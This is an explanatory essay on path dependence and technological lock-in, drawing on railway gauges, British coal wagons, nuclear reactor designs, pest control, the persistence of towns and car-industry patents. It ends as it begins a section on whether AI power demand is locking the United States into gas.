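The historian Peter Scott disagreed in *The efficiency of Britain's silly little bobtailed coal wagons* (1999). He argued that larger wagons in common ownership would have saved the railways a great deal, and that the supposed advantages for coal users were mostly false because he found that few users benefited from small deliveries. As Puffert reports Scott's estimates, replacing the wagons and the facilities built for them would have cut operating costs by about 56 per cent and earned a social return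 of about 24 per cent on the investment. Van Vleck had estimated much smaller savings, largely by assuming that the regulations and scattered ownership would stay as they were. Van Vleck replied to Scott the same year in *In Defense (Again) of “Silly Little Bobtailed” Coal Wagons*, so the estimates remain in dispute.

Scott (2001), in *Path dependence and Britain's "coal wagon problem"*, finds two obstacles that explain why nobody took the available return of 24 per cent. A railway could not modernise step by step, because it would save little until most of the old wagons had gone. It also could not afford to replace them all at once, because politicians insisted on compensation for the owners. Compensation can spoil a good investment. Suppose, using invented numbers, that new wagons and facilities cost 100 and save 24 a year, so society earns 24 per cent. If the railway must also pay 150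 to the owners of the old wagons, it earns 24 on an outlay of 250, or 9.6 per cent. It also has to wait for most of that until the change is nearly complete.

Whether this was a remediable inefficiency depends on how one counts the compensation. Liebowitz and Margolis use the *Hicks–Kaldor standard*, under which a change is an improvement if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they do so. Compensation moves money from railways to wagon owners without using up labour or steel, so on this standard it should not count against the change. The cost of reforming the law should count, but Puffert observes that Scott did not estimate it, so Puffert leaves the classification open.

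Scott's figures allow a rough bound on the cost of reform. If the savings had lasted indefinitely and society had wanted a return of 10 per cent, the reform would have been worthwhile as long as it cost less than 1.4 times as much as the new wagons and facilities. It is hard to see how changing the rules on wagons could have cost that much. If Scott is roughly right about the savings, this was probably a mistake that people could have corrected.

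The government also had the means to correct it. According to Gibbins, Parliament passed a law in 1919 that allowed the state to buy out the owners, but no government used it. In 1939 the government requisitioned most private wagons for the war and pooled them with the railways' own. The Minister of Transport told the House of Commons that the pool had brought "substantial operating economies" (Hansard, 1946). He was defending his own policy, but if he was right, common control saved money even before anyone built a larger wagon.

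In January 1948 the newly nationalised transport authority paid £43 million for 544,000 private wagons, a number equal to about 45 per cent of the working stock of 1,218,000 that the minister reported in Hansard (1948). Puffert writes that a remedy followed quickly once the property rights changed, but Gibbins describes a slower process. The authority scrapped 55,000 of the wagons in the first year, but 27 per cent were still running ten years later, partly because steel was short. Nationalisation removed the obstacle to replacing the wagons, but building new ones still took a decade.

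Sceptics have two reasonable answers. One is that the rigid rules may have been part of a bargain. Williamson suggested that governments sometimes deliberately make an arrangement hard to change so that the parties can trust it, and collieries might not have bought wagons without such protection. The other is that Parliament, rather than the market, created the problem. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) limit their claim to private markets and say that less is known about other settings. This is a large exception, because railways, power grids and telephone networks have nearly all operated under rules of this sort. David makes a related complaint that Liebowitz and Margolis dropped Williamson's distinction between remedies that private parties can arrange and those that need a government.

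Scattered property rights held back the mines as well as the railways. In *Path dependence, fragmented property rights and the slow diffusion of high throughput technologies* (2006), Scott finds that many separate landowners held the mineral royalties on British coal. This kept mining companies from concentrating their workings, and so from using modern haulage underground.

### People with different aims

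The coal wagons were a burden to people who wanted roughly what their grandparents had wanted, which was cheap coal. Liebowitz and Margolis's test is harder to apply when aims change. They judge a choice by the discounted value of the costs and benefits that people could have known about when they made it. Later people may want something else, and a choice that passes this test can make it expensive for them to get.

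Suppose one generation can build system A, worth 10 a year to it, or system B, worth 8. It builds A. Fifty years later, people have reconsidered what they want, and B is now worth 6 a year more to them than A. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a permanent gain of 6 a year is worth 120. If switching costs 100, they switch. If it costs 150, they stay with A. Nobody made a mistake, so this is second-degree path dependence either way. But compared with people who had inherited B, they are worse off by 100 if they switch and by 120 if they stay.

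The first generation might have been able to spend an extra 20 to build A in a way that cut the later switching cost from 150 to 50. Its successors would then have gained 120 − 50 = 70 by switching. Discounted over fifty years at 5 per cent, that gain would have been worth only about 6 to the first generation, so it would have refused to spend the 20 even if it had known for certain that its successors would want B.

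That refusal has a good defence. At 5 per cent, 20 grows to about 229 in fifty years, so the successors would be better off if the first generation built the cheaper version of A and left them the savings. They could then pay the full 150 to switch and have 79 left. Christiano's flexible influence is meant to be a fund of this kind. But the defence depends on somebody actually saving the money and passing it on, whereas the Hicks–Kaldor standard requires only that the winners could pay.

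Liebowitz and Margolis recognise that some of the people affected by a choice may not be born yet, and their landowner example partly addresses this. An owner can invest on behalf of future residents because a site they will want is worth more today. However, the owner has to guess what they will want. That is feasible if they will want warm houses and short journeys, but much less so if what matters to people has changed by then.

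David concludes that where increasing returns are strong, governments should mostly avoid picking winners. He thinks they should instead try to delay commitments that are hard to reverse, for longer than impatient buyers and sellers would like, and use the time to learn more about the alternatives. Meanwhile, people alive now must do without the new system or make do with a temporary one. How long governments should wait depends on how fast useful information is arriving and, where people are still working out their aims, on how fast they are making up their minds.

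## What do railways, reactors and pest control show about lasting commitments?

Postponing a commitment helps only if people also postpone building. If they build while they argue, the cost of changing course can grow faster than the money set aside to pay for it, as it did on Australia's railways. Puffert (2001), in *Path Dependence in Spatial Networks*, recounts how New South Wales chose a gauge of 5 feet 3 inches in the early 1850s and persuaded Victoria and South Australia to do the same. It then hired a new chief engineer and took his advice to use 4 feet 8.5 inches instead. Victoria had already ordered equipment from Britain, so it asked the colonial administration to intervene, but the administration refused on laissez-faire grounds.

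In 1853 the estimated cost of putting this right was £15,000 to £20,000. By 1897 it was £2.4 million and by 1913 £12.1 million, which is growth of between 11 and 12 per cent a year for sixty years. If the colonies had put £20,000 into a fund at 5 per cent in 1853, it would have held about £374,000 in 1913, or 3 per cent of what they needed. So it isn't always safe to leave a problem to later generations along with the money to fix it. (The comparison is a little unfair, because Australians were also richer by 1913 and had far more railway to benefit from a common gauge.)

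Australia's governments argued for decades over how to divide the cost. Between 1957 and 1982 the national government sponsored new standard-gauge routes linking the state capitals. Victoria and South Australia did not convert their most important lines until the 1990s.

### Why there were so many gauges

Most engineers who departed from Stephenson's gauge had practical reasons. From the mid-1830s some locomotive builders found it too cramped for powerful engines that were easy to maintain, and some civil engineers expected a broader track to give a faster and steadier ride. Changes in locomotive design soon removed much of the broader track's advantage. By the 1860s narrow gauges had become fashionable, as they could follow sharper curves through mountains. The gauge a region got therefore depended a good deal on when it started building railways and which engineers it hired.

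Isambard Kingdom Brunel gave the Great Western Railway, west of London, a gauge of 7 feet. He thought the line would serve a self-contained district that had little need to exchange traffic with other railways. By 1845 the public was complaining about the places where his track met Stephenson's narrower gauge, and Parliament investigated and then restricted the spread of the broad gauge. The company laid a third rail on its busiest routes so that trains of both gauges could use them, and converted to the narrower gauge in stages between 1868 and 1892.

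Puffert's *Standardization of Track Gauge on North American Railways* (2000) traces the gauges of whole regions to single companies. Most of the South's first railways used 4 feet 8.5 inches, but a line out of Charleston used 5 feet, and the city's merchants managed to extend that line towards the Mississippi. Other railways joined it and copied its gauge. Ohio got 4 feet 10 inches because an early railway there bought a surplus locomotive built for that width. The promoters of the Erie Railroad chose 6 feet partly to stop traffic from leaving their line. An anonymous journalist had warned in 1832 that differing widths would produce "an infinitude of vexations, transfers and delays". By the 1860s the continent had nine separate gauge regions and six gauges in wide use.

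Puffert also simulated the process with 256 small railways on a square grid. Each new line's gauge depended on its own preference and the value of matching its neighbours, and the line could later convert at a cost of 10. Apart from what it gained from its immediate neighbours, a railway gained 0.08 for every line in its network. In one run, construction ended with 160 lines in a broad-gauge network and two narrow-gauge networks of 15 and 81. Moving from the smallest network to the largest was worth about 145 × 0.08 = 11.6, and all 15 lines converted. Moving from the network of 81 was worth only 6.3 at first and 7.5 after the 15 had joined, and only one of its lines converted. Puffert calculates that the railways were getting about 73 per cent of the benefits they could have had, net of conversion costs, if the other 80 had converted too.

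He then repeated the run after shifting the railways' preferences by one ten-thousandth. One railway chose the narrow gauge instead of the broad one, which happened to join the two narrow-gauge networks, and every broad-gauge line eventually converted to narrow. Arthur's model has a single market that one technology eventually takes over. When users benefit only from matching their neighbours, several standards can survive side by side, and the loss comes mainly from the borders between them.

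Even engineers who favour a broader gauge expect only small gains from it. Using a mixture of gauges was more expensive than forgoing those gains. Gross (2019) reports in *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* that in the 1850s each change of gauge delayed freight by a full day. Later, railways lifted the cars and swapped their wheels, but this required yards full of spare wheel sets, and the mismatched cars damaged the track and sometimes risked tipping over on curves.

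### Thirteen thousand miles in two days

North America got rid of most of this diversity in gauge between 1866 and 1886, after large quantities of Midwestern grain began moving east by rail. Railways that wanted a through route sometimes paid others to change gauge. Two American companies paid much of the cost of a third rail across southern Ontario, and the Pennsylvania Railroad took long leases on lines in Ohio and narrowed their gauge. Liebowitz and Margolis would expect this of companies that could profit by fixing the problem.

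The South was the last region to convert. The Illinois Central converted its 548-mile line to New Orleans in July 1881, and several of its partners and rivals followed. Each conversion created new breaks of gauge inside the region, which left the remaining lines worse off if they kept their old gauge. In 1885 their managers agreed to change together. On 30 May 1886 they stopped their trains, and gangs of workers began moving one rail inwards by three inches. In about 36 hours they converted 13,000 miles to 4 feet 9 inches, close enough to the standard for cars to run through.

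The conversion was cheap. Gross estimates that it cost at least $1.2 million, and Puffert cites a figure of $150 a mile, which would bring the total to nearly $2 million. Most of the money in a railway is in the roadbed, which the workers could leave alone. One company spent about 1.6 times as much on conversion as its breaks of gauge had directly cost it the year before. If conversion eliminated that whole cost, the company recovered its money in less than 20 months.

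Most of these railways belonged to the Southern Railway & Steamship Association, a cartel founded in 1875 to end price wars. Gross used its records to find out who gained from the conversion. They cover 52 routes from northern ports to southern cities, on which shippers could send goods entirely by rail or use a steamship that avoided the breaks of gauge. On the shorter routes, where a fixed delay matters most, the all-rail share of traffic rose from 40 to 56 per cent after the conversion. On the longest routes it fell from 23 to 19 per cent. Total shipments grew no faster on short routes than on long ones, and the cartel's listed rates barely changed. The railways therefore took business from steamships and kept the savings, giving customers better service but not lower prices, at least until 1890.

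Gross argues that the cartel may have made the conversion possible, because it let the companies plan together and recover their costs through high prices. The argument is reasonable but rests on a theoretical model. The Illinois Central and the Mobile & Ohio had both converted by 1885 without belonging to the cartel. Much of the South would probably have followed them even without it, though perhaps over several years and with more disruption.

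Spain had fewer parties to bring together than the South did, but it still has not converted its railways. It chose a broad gauge in the 1840s, when its trains exchanged little traffic with France, and the difference mattered little until Spain joined the European Union's economy. By then the network was large. An estimate from 2001 or earlier put the cost of converting it at $5 billion, more than 150 times what the South spent in 1886, which Gross puts at $31 million in 2019 dollars. The Netherlands and the German state of Baden also chose broad gauges but regretted it within about fifteen years. Both converted in the 1850s, when they had little track to move.

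Some countries have added a second gauge. Japan built its bullet-train lines to Stephenson's gauge from 1964 because its old gauge of 3 feet 6 inches was unsuitable for high speeds, and Spain used Stephenson's gauge for its fast lines so that they could connect with France's. Both countries now have an awkward break of gauge at home. Australia and Argentina each have three gauges in regional use, and Puffert, in *Tracks across Continents, Paths through History*, says the breaks in India and Australia are still an expensive burden on commerce.

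### Reactors that came from submarines

A railway must be compatible with neighbouring railways, but a utility can build any kind of reactor and feed the same grid. If reactor designs lock in, it must be for other reasons, mainly that engineers, suppliers and regulators know the established design better.

Nearly all the world's power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the fuel and to slow down the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. Other designs use heavy water, gas and graphite, or liquid sodium. Cowan's *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) attributes the light-water reactor's dominance largely to early adoption and heavy development. The design came from American nuclear submarines, where a compact reactor mattered more than cheap electricity. During the Cold War the US government wanted to demonstrate a peaceful use of nuclear energy quickly and,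 in Puffert's summary of Cowan's argument, valued speed above finding the most efficient technique.

The US Department of Energy's *Nuclear Industry Innovation Pathway Study* (2017) describes how a federal programme set out to create a market by bringing together experimental designs, manufacturers and utilities while demand for electricity was growing fast. From 1963 General Electric and Westinghouse offered complete plants at a fixed price, which removed much of the uncertainty for utilities and won both companies their first full-scale commercial orders. The two companies were sponsors in the economists' sense. They used the strategy that Liebowitz and Margolis recommended for the owner of a promising technology, but they used it to promote the technology that was already ahead.

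A learning curve gives an idea of what a latecomer faces. Suppose, with invented figures, that the cost of building a reactor falls by 10 per cent each time the number built doubles. A new design would be 20 per cent cheaper than the old one at equal experience, but the old one has 100 plants behind it. The new design catches up at plant number

*n* = 100 × 0.8^(1/*b*), where *b* = −log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.152,

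which is about 23. Its first plant costs 61 per cent more than another of the old kind. By the time it draws level, its backers have spent an extra amount equal to the price of three and a half old plants. If costs fell by only 5 per cent with each doubling, the fifth new plant would already be cheaper. The strength of this kind of lock-in depends heavily on how much builders really learn.

Cowan writes that light water "is considered inferior to other technologies", and Puffert reports that Cowan had scientific and engineering reasons for thinking so. But settling the question would require rivals that had received the same decades of money and practice, and none had. Liebowitz and Margolis's complaint about hypothetical electric cars applies here almost unchanged. Cowan explains well why the industry stopped looking for alternatives, but he makes a much weaker case that it would have found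 a better one.

AIER's *Nuclear Power* (2026), a paper from a free-market think tank, counts 94 operating reactors in the United States, down from a peak of 112 in 1990. It expects owners in a free market to keep a reactor running as long as it covers its operating costs, as with any durable equipment. The choice of design reopens only when someone orders a new plant.

Several companies have now done so. TerraPower, which Bill Gates founded, is building a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming, and Kairos Power began nuclear construction in 2025 on a small test reactor in Tennessee that uses molten salt as its coolant. Both need uranium enriched to between 5 and 20 per cent, but the fuel industry developed to supply light-water plants, which use uranium enriched to below 5 per cent. In 2022 TerraPower delayed its opening by at least two years because the only commercial source of its fuel was Russian.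 Ontario, whose existing power reactors all use heavy water, approved a small light-water reactor in May 2025. Investors can therefore still choose a less common design, though it is harder, and even a place with long experience of another design may choose the most common one.

### Neighbouring farms

A farmer can control insects by spraying on a fixed timetable or by *integrated pest management*, which means monitoring the pests, tolerating damage that costs less than preventing it would, and relying where possible on crop rotation and the pests' natural enemies. In *Sprayed to Death*, Cowan and Gunby (1996) used increasing returns to explain why chemical spraying remained dominant.

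Spray drift is a large part of the reason. Wind carries insecticide from neighbouring farms and kills the predators that a farmer who doesn't spray depends on. The predators also move between fields, so a farmer gains if the neighbours keep them too. Suppose drift reaches only adjacent farms and a square block of farms agrees to stop spraying. In a block of 9, only the middle farm is safe from outside spray. In a block of 100, 64 are safe, and in a block of 400, 324 are. Railway companies could bargain with the few lines they connected to, but a farmer may have to persuade people several farms away.

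Learning adds to the problem. Wolff and Recke (2000), in *Path dependence and implementation strategies for integrated pest management*, cite an estimate that research spending on chemical control was about five times that on biological control. Chemicals are also easier to spread to new places than most knowledge about predators, since a company can sell much the same product everywhere, while integrated management has to suit the local crop, climate and pests. But after researchers found a parasite that controlled the woolly apple aphid in North America, more than 25 countries introduced it successfully. Growers' associations can also share the cost of scouting for pests.

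Wolff and Recke assume for their analysis that chemical control is the inferior method. It may well be, especially if we count the damage to health and wildlife that farmers don't pay for, but the answer will vary with the crop and the pest. There is much stronger evidence that farmers influence one another's choices than that they have all chosen badly.

Unlike Stephenson's gauge, pesticides also get worse with use. Insects that survive a spray pass on their resistance, so farmers need more of it or something new. In Arthur's terms, the method has increasing returns across a district but diminishing returns over time, and the diminishing returns can eventually outweigh the increasing ones. But spraying also kills the pests' predators, so a farmer who stops may for a while have more pests than before anyone started. Abandoning pesticides can therefore be expensive even when they have nearly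 stopped working.

According to Morse, Luck and Grafton-Cardwell (2011), imported natural enemies saved California's young citrus industry from an insect called the cottony cushion scale, at a time when growers otherwise relied heavily on cyanide fumigation. In the late 1940s, new pesticides were so successful that researchers turned away from the basic biology and ecology of pests, which biological methods depend on. The industry still moved to biologically based management later, at different speeds in different regions.

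Arizona's cotton growers had a serious problem with whitefly. Ellsworth (2009), one of the people behind the recovery plan, describes the recovery in *50 years of the ICC & Moving AZ Forward*. From 1996 growers had effective insecticides that were also selective, meaning they killed the pest but spared more of its natural enemies. Such a chemical works rather like a converter between chemical and biological control. By 2000 cotton, vegetable and melon producers had also made agreements across their crops. Growers kept using chemicals, and the change did not require every farmer in the state to switch at once.

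Occasionally an accident ends a lock-in by removing the installed base. Wolff and Recke report that after bush fires destroyed cocoa plantations in Ghana in 1983, farmers who would have had to pay to replant the trees switched to vegetables.

### What made some reversals cheap

| Commitment | Who had to act | How old and new could coexist | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baden's broad gauge | One government | Little need, as the network was small | Converted in 1854–55 |
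| Erie Railroad's 6-foot gauge | One main company and over 20 on its branches | Third rail along the main line | Main line done by 1878, branches in their own time |
| Gauge in the US South | 14 major companies, most in a cartel | Swapping wheels, at some cost | 13,000 miles converted in two days in 1886 |
| Australia's gauges | Separate colonial governments | Transfer at the borders | Still incomplete after more than a century |
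| Light-water reactors | Each utility separately | Any reactor can feed the grid | Still dominant, with a few rivals under construction |
| Whitefly control in Arizona | Growers of several crops | Selective insecticides | Joint agreements by 2000 |

Having few owners helps less than one might expect. Fourteen southern companies converted to a common gauge in two days, while a few Australian governments failed to agree on one and convert in a century. Each company stood to profit, and they had an organisation in which to settle the details. The colonies needed somebody to impose a split of the costs, and the one authority that could have done so in 1853 declined. A common authority is therefore most useful when the gains are uneven, as they also were with Britain's coal wagons. It doesn't guarantee a conversion, as Spain's example shows, because the government may reasonably decide against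 the expense.

Converters also did less to prolong old systems here than feared. The Erie's third rail let its branch companies convert 1,500 miles of track at their own pace and let owners run broad-gauge locomotives until they wore out, which cut the total cost. The Canadian Grand Trunk Railway tried wheels that adjusted to either gauge, found they worked badly, and converted its track. A good converter seems to make a transition cheaper if the owners already intend to finish it.

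The size of the installed base probably matters most, but only relative to what people would gain by changing it. American grain traffic grew quickly while rails could still be moved by just pulling up spikes, so the benefit of conversion came to exceed the cost. In Australia, hardly any trains needed to cross a border when conversion was cheap, and by the time they did, it cost millions. Puffert thinks North American railways could have resolved even a much greater diversity of gauges, which is easy to believe given how little they spent. However, historians picked these few cases because something interesting happened, so we can't tell from them how often the cost of conversion outgrows the benefit.

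Spain prepares cheaply for a change of track gauge by laying concrete sleepers with fittings for both gauges during routine maintenance. Each year of repairs lowers the cost of a later conversion. The method works only if the country knows which gauge it would convert to, so it cannot help planners who expect to want a change but do not yet know which one.

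## What do natural experiments and laboratory tests find?

Few people write histories of technologies that took an early lead and then easily gave way to something better, so case studies are a biased sample. Historians also cannot observe what would have happened if people had chosen a different technology, which is why the merits of the light-water reactor remain unsettled.

In *The Missing Link Between the Theory and Empirics of Path Dependence*, Vergne and Durand (2010) complain that it remains unclear why path dependence occurs in some settings and not in others, why it only sometimes leads to inefficient outcomes, and how researchers can support their claims about it. They recommend fewer historical case studies and more simulations, experiments and studies of what would otherwise have happened. Simulations such as Puffert's model railways can show what is possible under given assumptions.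 Economists have often studied towns to find out what actually happens.

Towns have increasing returns for much the same reason as a telephone network. Employers and workers want to be near each other, so a town attracts more of both as it grows. Researchers can also compare hundreds of towns, with records going back centuries, and occasionally an event destroys many of them or removes the reason they were built.

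### Towns that outlived their purpose

Boats once carried tobacco from inland Virginia down the James River to a set of rapids. Ocean-going ships coming upriver could not pass them, so people had to unload the cargo there and move it overland, which is called *portage*. A market grew up there, then banks and other services, and eventually the city of Richmond. In the nineteenth century, canals and railways removed the need to stop there.

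*Portage and Path Dependence* (Bleakley and Lin, 2012) studies what became of such places. Many of the rapids lie on the *fall line*, where the rivers of the American South and Mid-Atlantic drop from the uplands to the coastal plain. Bleakley and Lin included every point where a major river crosses this line, whether or not they could confirm that traders had used it, so the survival of a city did not affect which places they chose.

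In 2000, census tracts within 15 miles of a crossing had about three times the population density of otherwise similar tracts in the same river basin. (The coefficient is 1.11 in natural logarithms, and *e*^1.11 ≈ 3.) The sample has 21,452 tracts, but they lie in only 53 river basins, so the estimate is imprecise, and ratios from about 1.6 to 6 are consistent with the data. With county data, the ratio is about 2.5.

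Portages with few farms upstream attracted little trade, and their towns are still smaller today. A crossing with twice as much land draining into the river above it has a population density about 38 per cent higher. Augusta, on the large Savannah River, is roughly ten times the size of Louisville, Georgia, which stands at the falls of the much smaller Ogeechee. The Mississippi carries so much water that it forms no rapids where it crosses the fall line, and there is no city there.

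Water-transport jobs had nearly vanished from these places long before 2000. The average fall-line county had 13.1 per cent of all such jobs along its river in 1880 and 2.6 per cent in 1930. But the towns did not shrink, and people became more concentrated around them.

The durability of old buildings probably does not explain this. Bleakley and Lin found that only a small share of today's housing dates from the portage era, and that this share is smaller near portages than elsewhere. Housing near portages also costs about the same as in other equally dense places. Bleakley and Lin cannot rule out some large asset that they did not measure, but more likely, people go where other people already are.

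This seems to do little harm. The land around Richmond is about as flat as the land further along the James, and a city would probably have done equally well at many points on the river. In Liebowitz and Margolis's terms, this looks like first-degree path dependence.

### Roman towns in France and Britain

A town can also stay put after a better site has become available. Michaels and Rauch (2013) explain how with a simple model in *Resetting the Urban Network*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that living in an existing town adds 5 to what a person produces and living at a good site adds 3. The good site used to be inland, where the town is, but is now on the coast. Someone who stays in the town gets 5 and someone who moves to the empty coast alone gets 3, so everyone stays, though each would get 8 if they all moved. If a disaster wipes out the town, people no longer have a reason to stay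 inland, and the next town grows up on the coast. If living in a town added only 2, people would move to the coast without a disaster.

The fall of the Western Roman Empire was a disaster of this kind for Britain but not for France. The sample has 74 Roman towns in Britain and 167 in France, and towns in the two countries had developed similarly. After the last legions left Britain around 410, its towns stopped functioning and did not begin to recover until about 600. French towns shrank, but many survived.

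Meanwhile the best sites had changed. Roman towns depended on roads, but in the Middle Ages the roads decayed and boats improved, so access to the sea or a navigable river became more valuable. When towns returned to Britain, they were about two and a half times as likely to have such access as Roman towns had been, while in France there was little change.

Michaels and Rauch measure persistence by dividing the rate at which later towns appear near Roman sites by the rate elsewhere. From the early Middle Ages until about 1700, this ratio was roughly three times as high in France as in Britain. The Economic History Society's *Bad Locations* (2018) reports that 16 of France's 20 largest cities today are near Roman towns, compared with 3 of Britain's 20 largest.

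This comparison covers only two countries, however many towns are in the data, and the countries differed in other ways. The best reason to doubt that those differences explain the result is that the British were not always quicker to relocate. Towns persisted about equally in both countries between the Iron Age and the Roman period, and again from the Middle Ages to the Industrial Revolution. Within France, towns that had a bishop in the fourth century were much more likely to survive than those without one, which survived at about the British rate. A bishop provided local services and gave people a reason to stay, which probably helped keep everyone's expectations fixed on the same place.

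This is one of the few studies to estimate the size of the loss. In a later draft, Michaels and Rauch (2014) estimate that if all French towns with at least 5,000 people in 1200 had had access to water transport, their total population in 1800 would have been 23 to 29 per cent higher. Many of those towns were far from any suitable site. If only those within 25 kilometres of water transport had gained access, the increase would have been 10 to 12 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent in Britain.

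Even the smaller figure probably overstates the loss. It rests on the assumption that water access caused the faster growth of the towns that had it, and it leaves out the cost of moving a town. Some of the additional townspeople would also presumably have come from the countryside, where they were already producing something. Canals were a partial remedy, and the French began more than 1,880 kilometres of them between 1200 and 1800. A canal is rather like a converter, since it brings the new transport system to the old site. Among towns without natural water access, those that got a canal grew faster.

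The published abstract of *Resetting the urban network* (2018) concludes that history "trapped many French towns in suboptimal locations" but gives no figure for the loss. British towns escaped this only because the collapse there had been so complete. Michaels and Rauch cite historians who think that Britain's economy fell below its pre-Roman level in the fifth and sixth centuries.

### Why a bombed city's recovery is hard to interpret

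In the last five months of the Second World War, American bombers destroyed large parts of many Japanese cities. If small events can shift people from one place to another, destruction on this scale should have changed how Japan's population was distributed among its cities. Davis and Weinstein (2002), in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, tested this with population figures for 303 cities.

They used deaths and destroyed buildings per head to estimate how much of each city's wartime change in relative size was due to bombing, then compared that with its growth after the war. A coefficient of 0 would mean that the losses were permanent, and −1 would mean full recovery. The estimate for 1947 to 1960 was −1.05, but fast-growing cities may have attracted more bombs. Allowing for growth before the war changed the estimate to −0.76, which means that by 1960 cities had regained about three-quarters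 of the relative size they had lost to bombing. Recovery was complete by 1965. Government rebuilding money made little difference.

Davis and Weinstein think the main reason is natural advantage. Harbours and plains remain after bombing, so people return to the same places. Japan's long history fits this view, since the ranking of its regions by population density in 725 resembles the ranking in 1998 (a correlation of 0.71). They think increasing returns determine how tightly people cluster in these places. The five largest regions held 18 per cent of the population in 1872 and 41 per cent in 1998, after the country had industrialised.

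But lock-in could produce the same recovery. If everyone expects a ruined city to fill up again, it makes sense for each person to go back, and the city fills up. Takeda and Yamagishi (2024), in *The economic dynamics of city structure*, try to separate the two explanations by studying the recovery of different parts of Hiroshima. The atomic bomb destroyed almost every building within 2 kilometres of the centre and spared much of the outskirts. Within five years the centre was again the busiest part of the city, and features such as altitude and access to water do not explain why.

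They then built a model of where people in Hiroshima choose to live and work and estimated it from residents' choices between 1955 and 1975. The model reproduces the recovery only if people gain from being near one another. It also has another solution, in which the centre stays empty because everyone expects it to. That outcome was not observed, and the bombed centre may have had some unmeasured advantage. Davis and Weinstein (2004), in *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure*, had looked for signs of alternative outcomes in eight manufacturing industries across 114 Japanese cities and found none.

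The table compares what each explanation predicts for the events in these studies.

| Event | If natural advantage decides | If lock-in decides | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| American portages lose their use | Towns shrink | Towns stay | They stayed |
| Better sites appear, French towns survive | Towns move | Towns stay | Most stayed |
| Better sites appear, British towns collapse | Towns move | Towns move | Many moved |
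| Bombs destroy Japanese cities | Cities recover | Cities recover if people expect them to | They recovered |

Only the evidence from the portages and the French towns can distinguish between the explanations, and in both cases it favours lock-in. The bombing shows that destroying an installed base may not change a path if the site and people's expectations survive. Takeda and Yamagishi suggest that this is why studies of wartime destruction usually find temporary effects, while studies of other shocks often find lasting ones. A city can also recover as a whole while smaller changes within it last. According to Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction*, modest inequalities between Tokyo neighbourhoods persisted for decades after the firebombing.

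### Car makers and their patents

Findings about towns may not apply to technologies, for which there is less evidence. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) tracks car-industry patents across 80 countries over several decades. It separates "dirty" patents, for internal combustion engines, from "clean" ones, for electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars.

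Firms with a history of either dirty or clean invention tended to continue with the same kind. The work of other inventors also influenced what they invented. In Arthur's second table, a neglected technology stays undeveloped because nobody uses it. The patents suggest that a lack of earlier research may also hold it back. Some of the persistence could instead come from lasting differences in staff, since a firm that has always employed good engine designers will keep patenting engines.

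The firms could still change direction, however. They produced more clean patents and fewer dirty ones when fuel prices, including tax, were higher. Aghion and colleagues also simulated how much carbon taxes would have to rise for clean technology to overtake dirty technology.

A version of Pólya's urn shows why the timing of such a tax could matter. Suppose an industry has *D* dirty patents and *C* clean ones, and that without a tax each new patent is of either kind in proportion to these totals. A tax multiplies the odds of a clean patent by *k*. On average, then, *C* grows in proportion to *D*^*k*, and the two become equal when *D* has grown by a factor of

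(*D*₀/*C*₀)^(1/(*k*−1)),

where *D*₀ and *C*₀ are the totals when the tax begins.

With 90 dirty patents, 10 clean ones and *k* = 3, the factor is √9 = 3. Clean patents catch up when there are 270 of each, after 440 new patents. If the government waits until there are 180 dirty patents and 10 clean ones, catching up takes about 1,340 new patents. Once clean patents catch up, the government could remove the tax, and on average the shares would stay even. These numbers are invented, and real inventors do not copy the past so mechanically. But if past patents do influence new ones, a temporary push can have a lasting effect. Like the subsidy for Arthur's technology B, it costs more if it comes late.

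### Markets in the laboratory

Experimenters can run the same market repeatedly, which is impossible with historical cases such as the Roman Empire. Participants choose between two platforms, and their pay depends on how many others choose the same one. Because the experimenter sets the payoffs, it is clear which platform is better, whereas this was disputed for Dvorak and Betamax. The experimenter can give the worse platform a head start and see whether the group ever leaves it.

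The difficulty is that small laboratory groups can easily leave an established system. In the example from the beginning, when conversion was free, people preferred the new system once more than 40 per cent of the others used it. Suppose each participant tries the new system in one round out of five. In a group of four, the new system can sustain itself once three people use it at the same time. The chance of that is about 2.7 per cent in any one round, but 75 per cent over fifty rounds. In a group of 100, 41 people must use it at the same time, and the chance of that over fifty rounds is less than one in a thousand.

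Participants are also more willing to experiment when a wrong guess costs them one round's pay than they would be if they had to replace a locomotive. If a small group with free switching soon abandons a worse platform, that is weak evidence that an industry would do the same. The result would be more informative if the group stayed with the worse platform, because it would have failed to coordinate under very favourable conditions.

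### How strong is the evidence for each claim?

There is now good evidence that history affects outcomes. Bleakley and Lin's study is the most convincing, because rapids determined the sites, the rapids later lost their use, and the sample includes places where no city grew. But the effect is not universal. In their review, *What Future for History Dependence in Spatial Economics?*, Lin and Rauch write that "History (sometimes) matters" and call for better evidence on when it does.

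There is also good evidence that the effects can last for generations, at least for towns. Portage cities have lasted more than a century after their portages became obsolete, and French towns have stayed on their Roman sites for well over a thousand years. For technologies, the patent study covers only decades. It found that firms respond to fuel prices, which suggests that a determined government could shift technologies sooner.

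The evidence that people end up with something much worse than an available alternative is weak. The portage cities do not seem to be badly placed, and the Japanese studies did not find cities stuck in a worse position after the war. Michaels and Rauch cite a 1993 article, "Does History Matter Only When It Matters Little?", and offer France as a case where it mattered a great deal. France is the best statistical case here for a harmful lock-in, but going without 10 to 12 per cent more townspeople after six centuries is a moderate loss, even before subtracting the cost of moving Dijon to a navigable river.

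## Is the AI buildout committing power systems to gas?

The claim that AI companies are locking the United States into gas is a forecast, because they began building their own gas-fired power plants there only in 2024. By contrast, economists can estimate what French towns lost by staying on their Roman sites because many centuries have passed.

The forecast draws on an established theory. In 2000 Gregory Unruh took Arthur's idea of increasing returns, added laws and institutions, and called the result *carbon lock-in*. Gui and Dai's *Power Couple?* (2026), a paper on AI and renewable energy, summarises his argument that infrastructure, regulation, skills and past investment bind carbon-intensive technologies into a "techno-institutional complex" that is hard to change. A gas plant can run for decades, and it needs pipelines and trained staff. Its owners and suppliers have a reason to lobby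 for rules that favour gas, and such rules encourage more gas plants. In a 2016 review, Karen Seto and colleagues also counted energy users' habits as a source of lock-in. On this theory, reliance on gas can continue after any particular plant closes, much as railways kept Stephenson's gauge after his original rails were gone.

### How much have companies built?

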